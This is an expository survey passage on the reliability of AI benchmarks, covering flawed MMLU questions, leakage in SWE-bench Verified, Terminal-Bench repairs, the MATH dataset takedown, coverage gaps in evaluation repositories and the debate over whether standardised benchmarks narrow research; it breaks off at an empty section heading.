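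Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of the 100 questions. One item suggested sending the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. Many faults seem to have arisen when people copied questions from textbooks and websites. In college chemistry, when a question ran over several lines, part of it sometimes became option A and the real option D disappeared. An econometrics question refers to "equation 16", which the test doesn't include.

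These faults made models look much less knowledgeable than they were. Ten leading models had scored between 55% and 60% on virology, but they scored between 86% and 93% when only the questions without faults were counted.

The evidence about rankings is weaker. Gema and colleagues point out that Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place in virology to first, but the old rank was among more than 50 models and the new one among only ten. On the 43 sound questions that remained, the best and worst of the ten were only three questions apart, and four models tied for first.

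On another subject, human sexuality, GPT-4's score fell from 91% to 43% when Gema and colleagues kept only the sound questions. Faulty questions can't explain this drop, because even if GPT-4 had answered all of them correctly, the experts would have had to throw out more than 80 of the 100 questions to produce it. The two scores probably come from runs that differed in some other way.

### Finding bad questions from the pattern of answers

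Experts can't check every question in every benchmark, so Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, adapted a method from the design of human exams to select questions for them to review. The method needs only a table of which models got which questions right.

The method starts from an assumption that most leaderboards make, which is that a model's average score captures all there is to know about its ability. If so, the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly must follow the Rasch model:

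*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *zⱼ*))

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *z* is the question's difficulty. A more able model has a better chance of getting each question right, so models that get one question right should also be more likely to get any other question right. A question that breaks this pattern is worth checking.

Suppose 90 models answer a sound question and a suspect one, and 60 get the sound one right. Only 10 of those 60 get the suspect one right, compared with 20 of the 30 that get the sound one wrong. The weaker models do better on the suspect question, which could easily happen if its answer key is wrong and the stronger models lose the point for answering correctly.

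Truong and colleagues measured this relationship with the tetrachoric correlation, which treats each right or wrong answer as the visible result of a hidden, continuous ability. They averaged each question's correlation with all the others and sent the 50 most suspicious questions to an expert. They also tried two related statistics. On GSM8K, where earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, all three statistics found bad questions faster than simpler methods, such as looking for questions on which models disagree, but none found every bad question.

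Truong and colleagues then applied the method to nine benchmarks. The reviewers included two licensed medical professionals, a native Thai speaker and a creator of the safety benchmark AIR-Bench. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84%) had real flaws. That figure covers only the most suspicious questions on one benchmark, so it isn't an error rate for benchmarks in general.

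Some faults are easy to understand once someone points them out. In one computer-security question, the task is to pick which of four terms is *not* a classic security property, but the answer key lists "availability", which is one. In a Thai exam, the scanning software probably misread the Thai numeral seven as a three, which left no correct option. An AIR-Bench prompt uses "bird" as slang for a woman, and models did better if they missed the slang and wrote about actual birds.

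Other flagged questions were sound, but HELM's scorer handled them badly, as with a GSM8K question where it accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". Truong and colleagues also had o1 review the first 100 GSM8K questions, and human inspection found about 30 of them invalid. About 28 of the 30 were scoring problems, so running the same questions with a better scorer would have avoided most of them.

The method misses a wrong answer key if every model gives the true answer, because they all score zero and there is no pattern to detect. It can also flag a good question if that question needs a skill the rest of the benchmark doesn't test. And models resemble one another more than human exam candidates do, so Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

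Truong and colleagues took their data from HELM's leaderboard, where Stanford had already run dozens of models on the same questions. Few research groups could afford to run that many models themselves. A bad question in a shared evaluation affects everyone who uses it, but the shared results can also be used to find it.

### Tasks that models have already seen

A sound task can lose its value when the answer gets into models' training data. SWE-bench Verified is the best-known case. Its 500 tasks come from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given the report and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its own fix satisfies hidden tests. The benchmark became a standard part of model announcements after its release in August 2024.

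OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, its version of the SWE-bench coding benchmark, partly because many of the tests were wrong, even though three engineers had reviewed each task before release (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI re-examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

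Some tests were too narrow. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tests were too wide. In another task, the description covers one bug, but the tests check the fixes for three.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If models need inside knowledge to pass any of these tasks, the highest score possible without it is about 84%. The best published score when OpenAI wrote was 80.9%. The 84% ceiling is approximate, because OpenAI considers some of the flawed tasks extremely difficult rather than impossible, but it suggests that the leading models had little room left to improve without inside knowledge.

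The other reason was leakage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the Django project, the tests need a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from Django's release notes.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three companies' models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about the tasks. Each could reproduce details of some tasks or their official fixes. Gemini reproduced one fix, including line numbers, when given little more than the task's ID. OpenAI was looking for the clearest examples, and GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to draw them out, so the test shows that leaks happened but not how much they raised scores.

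Flawed tests and leaked answers make each other worse. A model can't infer an arbitrary function name from a bug report, but it can reproduce one from its training data, so flawed tests favour models that were trained on the answer.

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, tried to measure the effect on scores. Their method first checks whether a project's code was in a model's training data. It shows the model the beginning of a snippet that recurs in the project and checks whether the model can supply the next word, choosing words that are rare elsewhere and hard to guess from context. If a model that had never seen the project would succeed with probability *P*₀, the chance of at least *k* successes in *n* tries is

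*p* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *P*₀^*i* (1 − *P*₀)^(*n* − *i*), summed over *i* = *k* to *n*.

For example, if *P*₀ is 0.1, the chance of 12 or more successes in 50 tries is about 0.3%, so 12 successes would be strong evidence that the model had seen the code. The method counts a task as leaked if it finds such evidence and the task's fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended.

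Wu and colleagues tested this method on three open models with known training data. It was much better than existing methods at telling leaked tasks from clean ones, and wrongly flagged at most about 10% of the clean ones. On the public leaderboard, the first step found all 12 projects in the training data of every closed model they analysed, so only the second step could separate leaked tasks from clean ones. For most of the top ten entries, it classified 174 of the 500 tasks as clean.

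The top entry combined a scaffold called TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed.

| Estimated difficulty | Solved, all tasks | Solved, clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 169 of 194 (87%) | 48 of 57 (84%) |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 205 of 261 (79%) | 73 of 91 (80%) |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19 of 42 (45%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| Over 4 hours | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 394 of 500 (78.8%) | 130 of 174 (74.7%) |

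Wu and colleagues report that the top ten entries' scores fell by 5% to 12% of their original values. This probably overstates the effect of leakage, because the clean set has a larger share of hard tasks. If TRAE had kept the same success rate at each level of difficulty, the change in the mix alone would have lowered its score to 76.3%, which accounts for more than half of its drop.

*BenchChecker* also emphasises that all ten entries lost at least a fifth of their score on tasks of one to four hours. With 25 clean tasks at that level, TRAE's loss amounts to about two tasks. Seven of the ten entries use models from the Claude 4 family, so these are far from ten independent results. Clean tasks may also differ from the others in ways the difficulty ratings miss, because developers later removed or rewrote their fixes.

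The effect seems to be shrinking. Among the best entries for each model, the relative drop went from 42.5% in 2023 to 5.2% in 2025. Wu and colleagues conclude that the benchmark can still track real progress, but OpenAI argues that recent gains on it mostly don't reflect better programming. The evidence fits a narrower claim than either of these.

Wu and colleagues average over the whole benchmark, and that average is still good enough to separate one generation of models from the next. OpenAI looked at the tasks that strong models still fail, which determine whether a model scores 79% or 81%.

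Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark, and uses 484 of the 500 tasks in its own runs. OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro, in which it found fewer and milder leaks. If everybody moves to SWE-bench Pro, its public tasks will face the same risk.

### Tasks that stop working

An agent task depends on much more than a question and an answer. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Each consists of instructions, a prepared software environment, a reference solution, tests, and limits on time and memory. Before release, people and language models reviewed the tasks and looked for ways to cheat. Within months of release, more than 50 user reports of faulty tasks were open.

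In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe auditing the benchmark with AI agents. One agent collects evidence about a task, including its files, logs of earlier attempts and users' complaints. Another compares the evidence with a fixed list of fault types and drafts a repair. A third challenges the verdict and reruns the reference solution to see if it still passes. The agents can only propose changes, and a human maintainer decides which to accept.

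The audit led to repairs of 28 tasks, nearly a third of the benchmark, and Buchanan and colleagues released the repaired version as Terminal-Bench 2.1. The audit newly identified 14 of these tasks, while earlier audits and public reports had identified the rest. Some tasks had more than one type of fault.

| Type of fault | Tasks | Typical cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tests disagree | 16 | The tests enforce a rule that the instructions leave out | Accept any solution that does what the instructions say |
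| Task drift | 12 | A software package, website or online service has changed since release | Remove the dependency or fix its version |
| Environment problem | 8 | Memory, time or processors are too limited | Allow at least 1.5 times what the reference solution needs |

Measured against the final list of 28 tasks, the workflow had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%, which implies that it flagged 35 tasks, including 20 on the list, and missed 8. Flagging 35 tasks at random would have caught about 11. The comparison is somewhat circular because the workflow helped to produce the list. Buchanan and colleagues describe the workflow as a way to decide what humans should look at first.

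A trial on another collection of tasks, Harbor-Index, gives cleaner evidence because people reviewed all 34 tasks in the sample. The workflow flagged 14 tasks, and the reviewers confirmed 12 of them. The workflow also missed some faults, including two bugs in shared grading code that together affected 13 tasks. An audit that checks tasks one at a time can overlook faults in the code they share.

Drift was the hardest fault for the agents to recognise. Two strong auditing agents mostly agreed about which fault each task had, with a kappa of 0.80 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For cheaper models, agreement about drift was 0.21 to 0.41. This makes sense, because a task's own files may look fine when something outside them has changed. Rerunning the reference solution is a better test, because it fails if the change has broken the task.

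### How much did the repairs matter?

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions of Terminal-Bench. Agents' scores changed by up to 12 percentage points and their rankings by up to three places. Five tasks accounted for almost two-thirds of the total change in pass rates across the repaired tasks. On one of them, polyglot-c-py, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80% because the old tests had been rejecting valid solutions.

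Some repairs lowered scores. A broken environment had left the tests for a task called overfull-hbox without the correct answer to compare against, so they passed solutions that should have failed. The pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the repair.

The two rankings were still very similar. Their Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.958. With *n* agents that each move *d* places, the formula is

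*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

For 19 agents, a rank correlation of 0.958 means that an agent typically moved about 1.6 places. The faulty version would therefore have led to nearly the same conclusions about which agents are strong and which are weak. This is a good reason not to discard every old result when an audit finds that a third of a benchmark needs repair.

But a correlation can be high even when closely ranked agents swap places. If only the top two agents had swapped, the correlation would have been 0.998, but the swap would matter a great deal to a company choosing between them. Correlation also doesn't measure changes in the scores themselves, and a change of 12 points could take a model past a safeguard threshold.

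The faults also made the strongest agents look less able than they were. Of the 28 repaired tasks, 19 were hard tasks that weak agents rarely solve. After the repairs, Claude Opus 4.6 with the Claude Code scaffold gained over 7 points more than expected from the general trend and climbed three places, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. CORE-Bench's faults also affected strong agents most.

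The time limits had a large effect even on sound tasks. More than half of the failed attempts on the repaired version ran out of time. Under the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with the Codex scaffold than with Terminal-Bench's own scaffold, Terminus-2. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, that gap closed, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. Most of the apparent difference in ability was due to speed, and everyone who used the default limits would have seen the same misleading gap.

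If several groups repair the same benchmark separately, they can create conflicting versions of it. Terminal-Bench 2.0 was corrected first by the AI company Z.ai and then in Terminal-Bench 2.1, and scores from the three versions aren't comparable even though their names are nearly the same. According to Buchanan and colleagues, Z.ai's changes to the environments alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Where instructions and tests disagreed, Z.ai usually rewrote the instructions to reveal what the tests checked, while Terminal-Bench 2.1 more often loosened the tests. Revealing what the tests check gives away part of the solution, so the two corrected versions can differ in difficulty.

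### When data and websites disappear

A task can also disappear. In January 2025, Art of Problem Solving (2025), a company that teaches mathematics online, asked Hugging Face to remove the MATH dataset and datasets derived from it. The company had found that more than 10,000 of MATH's 12,500 problems were nearly identical to problems on its own learning platform. Some of the problems came from competitions, which had given the company permission to use them, but it said its staff had written all of the solutions.

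Hugging Face took down the MATH dataset. On 10 January, Chenxi622 (2025) reported in *Can't find the dataset lighteval/MATH-Hard in the huggingface* that the Open LLM Leaderboard's maths test no longer ran in lm-eval. The test used MATH's hardest problems, which lm-eval downloaded from Hugging Face, so anyone without a saved copy could no longer run it. The Inspect Evals page for *MATH* carries a notice of the removal dated 16 January.

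The leaderboard was less affected. In T145's *Are no models being evaluated due to the lighteval/MATH-Hard dataset being unavailable?*, a user asked about the missing data, and the leaderboard's staff replied that their own evaluations still had access to it. For a while, Hugging Face could therefore produce scores that outsiders couldn't check by running the same code.

On the first day, one of lm-eval's developers suggested a workaround of loading another copy of MATH and keeping only the problems at level 5, the highest. A permanent fix took until 21 February. Meanwhile, users were finding their own replacements, which meant an obvious failure could become an error that nobody noticed.

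One user switched to a different copy and retested the same model, Phi-3.5-mini, and its score rose from 15.9% to 37.7%. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so the reported errors imply that the number of algebra problems had risen from about 300 to nearly 1,200. The replacement almost certainly included the easier levels, which would explain the higher score. The results table showed the same task name and version number as before, so a reader comparing the two scores would have had no warning of the change.

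Harnesses download software packages as well as data. A faulty update can break evaluations, as Hugging Face's version 4.0.0 did. A malicious update could steal the keys to paid model services, which are often stored on the machines that run evaluations.

Meta owned Papers With Code, the catalogue that Koch and colleagues used to measure how concentrated benchmarks are, and shut it down in July 2025. According to Coursera, the site had hosted more than 1,500 leaderboards, and its data is still publicly available. No evaluation stopped running, because the site only collected results. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* describes the loss of the maintained set of results tables and the interface that let other programs read them. CodeSOTA hopes to replace the site, so it has an interest in stressing what was lost.

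Researchers can still use the archive to study the years before the closure, but a study like Koch and colleagues' would need a new source for later results. The web address of Meta's original site now leads to Hugging Face, whose replacement is a feed of popular papers with links to their code. Niels, of Hugging Face's open-source team, has since been working to revive the original site with the help of AI agents.

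## Which capabilities do shared repositories leave unmeasured?

A shared repository measures only the abilities its maintainers chose to include, even if every task is sound and every scorer works. Maintainers can't implement every published evaluation, so they need rules for choosing. Even sensible rules can keep favouring the same kinds of test and leave gaps that nobody intended.

### How sensible criteria narrow a collection

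In 2025, Abbas and colleagues published six criteria they considered when choosing evaluations for Inspect Evals. An evaluation should have research citations, come from a major laboratory or academic group, and be hard enough to distinguish between frontier models. It should also have a clear scope, a verifiable method, and existing results for comparison. The maintainers also preferred tasks for agents to simple questions and answers.

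The citation criterion works against new tests because citations take time to build up, so any test of an ability that models acquired last month will have few. The need for existing results also works against new tests, since the first test of its kind has nothing to compare with. Asking that a test come from a major laboratory or academic group excludes most tests by people outside research, such as a nurse who collects the mistakes models make about drug doses. It also adds to the influence of the few institutions that already create many benchmarks.

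A preference for verifiable methods probably favours tasks that software can check. Verifying that a program passes its tests is much easier than verifying that a model gave good advice to someone whose father has just died. The difficulty criterion excludes tests that nearly every model passes. This makes sense for ranking models, but an easy safety test can still be worth running in case a new model fails it.

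The preference for agent tasks is different because it pushed the collection towards a capability that had been hard to measure. It still leaves less room for tests of ordinary conversation.

Selection criteria that each mildly favor familiar abilities can together favor them strongly. In an invented example, 80 candidate evaluations test familiar abilities and 20 test new ones. Each familiar candidate has an 80% chance of meeting each of the three criteria (citations, source and existing results), while each new one has a 40% chance. If the criteria are independent, about 41 familiar candidates and one new one meet all three, so new abilities fall from 20% of the candidates to about 3% of the final collection. The real effect is probably weaker, because the maintainers treated the criteria as things to consider rather than strict requirements.

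Abbas and colleagues' roadmap also recorded how hard each candidate evaluation would be to implement and which capabilities it covered, and they gave some priority to the least-covered areas. This should help fill known gaps. But an area often has little coverage because few researchers have published tests of it, so its candidates will also tend to have the fewest citations and existing results. Abbas and colleagues don't explain how they weighed coverage against citations and existing results in such cases, or report whether the gaps shrank.

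Practical limits narrow the choice further. Volunteers in five-week cohorts did much of the work, which suits benchmarks that an engineer can implement from a paper in that time. Tests with secret questions were also difficult to include, because their creators restrict access in different ways. Since May 2026, new evaluations have entered Inspect Evals only through its register, but these criteria and limits shaped much of the existing collection.

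### What the headings cover

Inspect Evals had nine categories in 2025: agents, assistants, coding, cybersecurity, knowledge, mathematics, multimodal tasks (which combine text with other material, such as images), reasoning and safeguards. The nine benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues chose for HAL cover coding, web navigation, science and customer service.

Coding is the only heading on both lists. None of the 12 distinct headings covers whether a model gives consistent answers, how well it works in languages other than English, how well people do their jobs with its help, or what happens when several agents interact. The headings also omit bias, toxicity and efficiency, which HELM measures, though it is now in maintenance mode. *A survey on evaluation of LLM-based agents* identifies cost-efficiency, safety and robustness as gaps in the testing of agents. HAL publishes costs, but many of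 them were double the true figure.

A missing heading doesn't prove that a collection has no relevant test, because maintainers can put the test under another heading. Inspect Evals has also grown by more than half since it published that list. A heading can also have few or no questions under it, so checking what a collection covers requires counting questions as well as headings. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google benchmark of questions that are easy for people. Three of its 23 categories, including analogical reasoning, have no questions. Causal reasoning has eight, while following strict instructions has 52.

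Some gaps exist because a repository can only hold tests that software can run. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues distinguish between what agents can do, how they interact with people, and how they affect institutions. They warn that results at one level may not carry over to another. Their example is a randomised trial by METR in which software developers took longer to finish tasks with AI tools, contrary to expectations. Tools have improved since then, so current ones may well save time. But a coding benchmark that runs without a developer can't measure whether the tools speed developers up or slow them down.

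Chen, Rabanser and colleagues also point out that evaluators can ask whether an agent can do a task alone or whether it helps a person do the task better. Repositories are much better suited to the first question. Favouring the least-covered areas won't change this, because evaluators can't install a trial with human participants from a repository and start it with one command. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note that leaderboard publishers influence which aspects of evaluation get attention, so these publishers can still make the imbalance worse or better.

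### Many benchmarks, few dimensions

The number of benchmarks in a collection can also overstate the range of capabilities it covers. If the same models do well on every benchmark, each additional score adds little information.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) measured this overlap for 19 models that had scores on five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, the coding benchmark HumanEval and GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. It used principal component analysis, which starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The method rescales the columns to have the same average and spread, then finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model.

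The first component accounted for 90% of the variation in the table. Its five weights were nearly equal, so it is close to a simple average of the rescaled scores. To see what 90% means, suppose that each pair of *K* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*. The first component's share of the variation is then

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*.

For five benchmarks, a share of 90% corresponds to a correlation of 0.875 between any two. Krakauer also gives a formula for the effective number of dimensions. If *λₖ* is the variance along component *k*, this number is

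(Σ*λₖ*)² / Σ*λₖ*².

This measure equals 5 if the five benchmarks are unrelated and 1 if they all put the models in the same order with the same spacing. The published variances give about 1.2, so the five benchmarks give little more information about how these models differ than one benchmark would.

Nineteen models is a small sample, but larger ones show a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten popular benchmarks. It uses factor analysis, a related method that models only the variation benchmarks share, and finds that one factor explains 75% of the total variation. Every benchmark's loading, or correlation with the factor, is above 0.76, so the factor explains at least 58% of each benchmark's variation (the square of the loading). Up to 42% could still be specific to a benchmark, so it would be wrong to treat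 the ten as interchangeable.

A more varied set of tests reveals more dimensions. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks, including summaries, legal contracts, dialogue and ethical judgement. It found eight factors, though the number depends partly on keeping enough factors to explain 85% of the variation. Sixty models is also few for 44 tasks. The analysis of 156 models treated more than 100 as the minimum for valid results.

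The eight factors often don't match the usual categories. GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tests, but GPQA was grouped with graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA with understanding long documents. MATH shared a factor with a test of whether summaries are faithful, perhaps because both require exactness. A collection with nine categories could therefore measure more or fewer than nine separate abilities, and the category names don't show which.

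Maimon and colleagues suggest using factors to judge whether a new benchmark would be redundant. If the factors are uncorrelated, they explain a share of the benchmark's variation equal to the sum of its squared loadings. For a benchmark with loadings of 0.8 and 0.4, they explain 0.64 + 0.16 = 80% of the variation, and the other 20% is unique to the benchmark. Maintainers could look for candidates with a large unique share instead of relying on category names. But a faulty benchmark can also have a large unique share, because random scoring errors don't correlate with anything else, so maintainers would still need to check the questions before accepting a candidate.

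### Why the overlap may come from the models

The correlations between benchmarks depend on which models are in the table, so they are not enough to show that most benchmarks measure the same ability or that a repository could drop many of them.

Suppose that two benchmarks test unrelated skills. Half of the models in a table date from 2023 and score about 30 on each benchmark, and the other half date from 2025 and score about 80. Within each year, the scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 5, and the scores on the two benchmarks are uncorrelated. Each benchmark's total variance is 650, with 25² = 625 from the gap between the years and 5² = 25 from differences within a year. Only the 625 is common to both benchmarks, so the correlation across the whole table is 625/650, or about 0.96. Shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children of different ages for the same reason,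 because both increase with age.

Krakauer points out that early models score badly on everything and later ones score well, which inflates the correlations between benchmarks. Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and their developers optimise them for well-known benchmarks. Scores could therefore be correlated even if the benchmarks don't test a single underlying ability.

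Krakauer found that the first component on four of the benchmarks explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It explained only 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, many of which work through problems step by step before answering. This could mean that models are becoming more specialised, but the later group contains only four models, and Krakauer calls the evidence too thin to confirm a second factor. Scores near the top of a benchmark also vary less, which can weaken correlations even if the models' abilities are as closely related as before.

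Dropping one of two benchmarks because past models scored similarly on both is risky for a repository. A new model with unusual training could be strong in one skill but weak in the other, and the remaining benchmark might not reveal the weakness.

Shared code can create a common factor too. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that principal component analysis treats the effects of one benchmark's instructions or answer format as part of the models' abilities. Factor analysis gives each benchmark its own error term, so a scorer bug that affects only one benchmark should distort the result less. But neither method can detect a bug that affects many benchmarks. If a harness fails to parse one model's answers on ten benchmarks, the ten low scores will look like low general ability.

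A shared judge could have the same effect. Maimon and colleagues used one model, DeepSeek-R1, to judge the answers to their 19 text-generation tasks. If it gave higher scores to certain models' style of writing, those models would do better on many of the tasks, and this bias could appear in the analysis as a skill.

### Does the choice of benchmarks change the winner?

When one factor dominates, almost any mix of benchmarks will rank a new model above one from several years earlier. The mix matters more when two models are close.

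Suppose model A scores 80 on every coding benchmark and 60 on every dialogue benchmark, while model B scores 70 and 75. In a collection with four coding benchmarks and one dialogue benchmark, A has the higher average, 76 to 71. With two of each, B has the higher average, 72.5 to 70. The mix of benchmarks can therefore change the ranking even if every task and scorer is perfect.

Real models with similar overall scores can differ in this way. Maimon and colleagues compared two models rated 1322 and 1316 on Chatbot Arena and found quite different profiles across the eight factors. Someone choosing a model to summarise contracts would learn more from the profiles than from the six-point difference.

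### Consistency, which an average hides

The way a harness reports results can also leave a model's consistency unmeasured. Most scores give the share of questions a model answers correctly, which doesn't show whether it would answer the same question correctly again.

Two models can both score 97% but fail in different ways. One always fails the same three questions in every hundred and gets the rest right. The other has a 3% chance of failing any question on any attempt. If a question counts as correct only when the model answers it correctly four times in a row, the first model still scores 97%, but the second scores 0.97⁴, or about 89%. Only the first model's user can learn which questions to avoid.

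Kelly and colleagues designed Humanity's First Exam to expose such differences. It has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models with repeated attempts.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated attempts at every variant in a group, their average fell to 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). All five could solve every group when allowed several attempts, so a simple lack of ability doesn't explain the failures. Across all models tested, the gap between what a model could solve in several attempts and what it solved consistently ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most reliable model to 80.1 for the least reliable.

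These figures don't show how often models fail at everyday questions in general, because the benchmark selected for failures. Each original question had to make at least one of five models fail at least once in four attempts, and reviewers kept only questions on which a failure would look absurd. The benchmark also leaves out agents, because every question takes a single turn. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports that models made significant progress over the previous six months.

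Still, models with similar ordinary scores can differ widely in consistency. The five best models are within about two points of one another on a single try, so a repository that selects tests to separate frontier models might reject this one as too easy. But their consistency scores are spread over 12 points. A collection of text questions would also miss a pattern in the mistakes, since 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text.

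A shared harness could report consistency without much new code. Inspect already has a setting for asking each question several times. Abbas and colleagues describe running 100 questions ten times each to decide how many repeats a benchmark needs before more would barely reduce the noise in the average score. A harness could use the same saved attempts to count how many questions a model got right every time.

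Running each task several times would cost the most for agents, whose mistakes can also do more damage than a wrong answer to a question. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report that testing several agents on the ExploitBench benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits. Running each task four times would roughly quadruple that.

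## Does standardisation hold back new evaluation methods?

Gaps in shared repositories would matter less if researchers kept inventing tests to fill them. Abbas and colleagues warned that the push for standards might stifle new evaluation methods. People who share this worry often point out that benchmarks have narrowed research on AI systems. Most of the evidence is of this kind, and it bears only indirectly on evaluation methods. When thousands of researchers compete on one benchmark, they may neglect kinds of AI that score badly on it, but researchers who study evaluation could still be inventing new tests. A popular benchmark even gives them something to improve on.

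### How benchmarks rescued AI research and then narrowed it

Koch and Peterson (2024) give the fullest history in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. They interviewed 45 people and traced the popularity of five approaches to AI across 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018.

In their account, AI researchers before the late 1980s had plenty of ideas but no good way to choose between them. The field's founders disagreed about what intelligence was and tested their programs on toy problems such as moving virtual blocks. The American defence research agency DARPA gave a few elite groups large grants with few conditions. Its managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work, so they judged it partly by how nervous the researchers looked when presenting it. Funding collapsed in the late 1980s, when AI products failed to perform as promised.

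In 1985 a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, proposed a competition in which teams would run their programs on data they had not seen, and the most accurate program would win the grant. The first contest, in 1987, was for speech recognition. A statistical program narrowly beat one built on hand-written rules, then won easily the following year, when five more teams joined. Linguists had dismissed such methods as "dumb engineering", so in this case a benchmark helped an unfashionable idea.

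The field narrowed much later, after a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. Its design was close to that of a 1989 network, but graphics chips let its creators train 60 million adjustable numbers instead of 10,000. From 2013, papers on neural networks multiplied while the number on other approaches stayed flat. Koch and Peterson call the result an epistemic monoculture, in which a few organisations steer the field towards one approach and accuracy is the only measure of success. They partly blame benchmarks, because a researcher who needs a top score to get published is safest making small changes to the current winner. They also blame the cost of data and computing, which gave large companies control of the research agenda.

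The history Koch and Peterson recount suggests that benchmarks alone don't create a monoculture. For 25 years after the first DARPA contest, researchers competed on benchmarks and still developed several rival families of methods. Peer reviewers and theorists also valued other qualities, such as learning from little data. Counts of papers can't show how much of the move to neural networks was due to benchmarks, to better hardware, or to neural networks working best. Koch and Peterson think it's impossible to say whether a monoculture produces knowledge better or worse than free exploration does.

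### What researchers might lose by dropping ideas early

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that the losses could be serious. They borrow the term "exaptation" from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and later serves another. For example, bones in the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became part of the middle ear. Research ideas can also find a new use, but only if somebody preserves them until then. Lotfi and colleagues call the loss of such ideas under benchmark competition an "exaptation tax".

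Standardised benchmarks may hold back new approaches in three ways. Competition on benchmarks favours groups with a lot of computing power and engineers, which drives out people from other disciplines. It also makes new approaches hard to try, because a newcomer has to compete with methods that others have spent years tuning. And a benchmark can measure only what its creators already know to be important, so work whose value will emerge later looks worthless.

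Their examples come from AI's past. Researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical methods dominated until about 2014. The LSTM, a kind of neural network that later powered voice assistants, also dates from 1997 and attracted little attention for a decade. The mathematics behind backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis about rounding errors.

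Some of the examples support a weaker conclusion than the paper draws. Neural translation may have had to wait for faster computers whatever the benchmarks were. Another example, the attention mechanism that is central to modern language models, came out of research on translation. Translation is part of language processing, which according to Koch and Peterson was one of the first fields to take up benchmark competitions. The example supports having many research communities with their own tests, but not having fewer tests.

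All of these ideas also succeeded in the end, and Lotfi and colleagues concede that they can't name an idea that was lost because of benchmarks. They reply that conservationists can't say which extinct species would have been useful either, but still have good reason to protect biodiversity. They also cite Klinger and colleagues, who analysed 110,000 papers and found that the variety of topics in AI research had stopped growing. The comparison with extinction seems too strong, since researchers can still pick up a neglected paper decades later. The usual harm is delay, which can be serious if the problem is urgent.

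A more obvious objection is that benchmark-driven research has been very successful. Lotfi and colleagues accept this but think the success used up older ideas, which a few stubborn researchers had kept alive while neural networks were out of fashion. They also argue that past success came on questions with clear answers, such as whether a photograph shows a bird. But people disagree about what makes a model safe or aligned with human values, and have to settle this by deliberation. If researchers adopt one measure too early, they may optimise for the wrong thing.

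This last argument does apply to evaluation methods. A refusal rate, for instance, is easy to calculate, but a model that refused every request would get a perfect score and be useless. Once a shared repository contains such a measure and scores for dozens of models, a better measure has to compete with all those published results. Lotfi and colleagues add that a measure is much harder to revise once lawmakers write it into regulations.

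They want to keep benchmarks but add other ways to succeed. A conference could rank papers once for novelty and once for benchmark results, then accept the best from each list. It could also draw lots between papers of about equal merit. Funders could support unpopular work for a limited time and check later what it produced. Conferences could also treat criticism of benchmarks as research in its own right, which would directly help people who develop new evaluation methods.

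Lotfi and colleagues argue that these proposals are worth pursuing because the field would waste only a little effort if they are wrong, but could miss what it most needs by ignoring them. Supporters of any neglected idea could say the same, so the argument doesn't help much in deciding how much effort to put into them.

### The case for competing on shared tests

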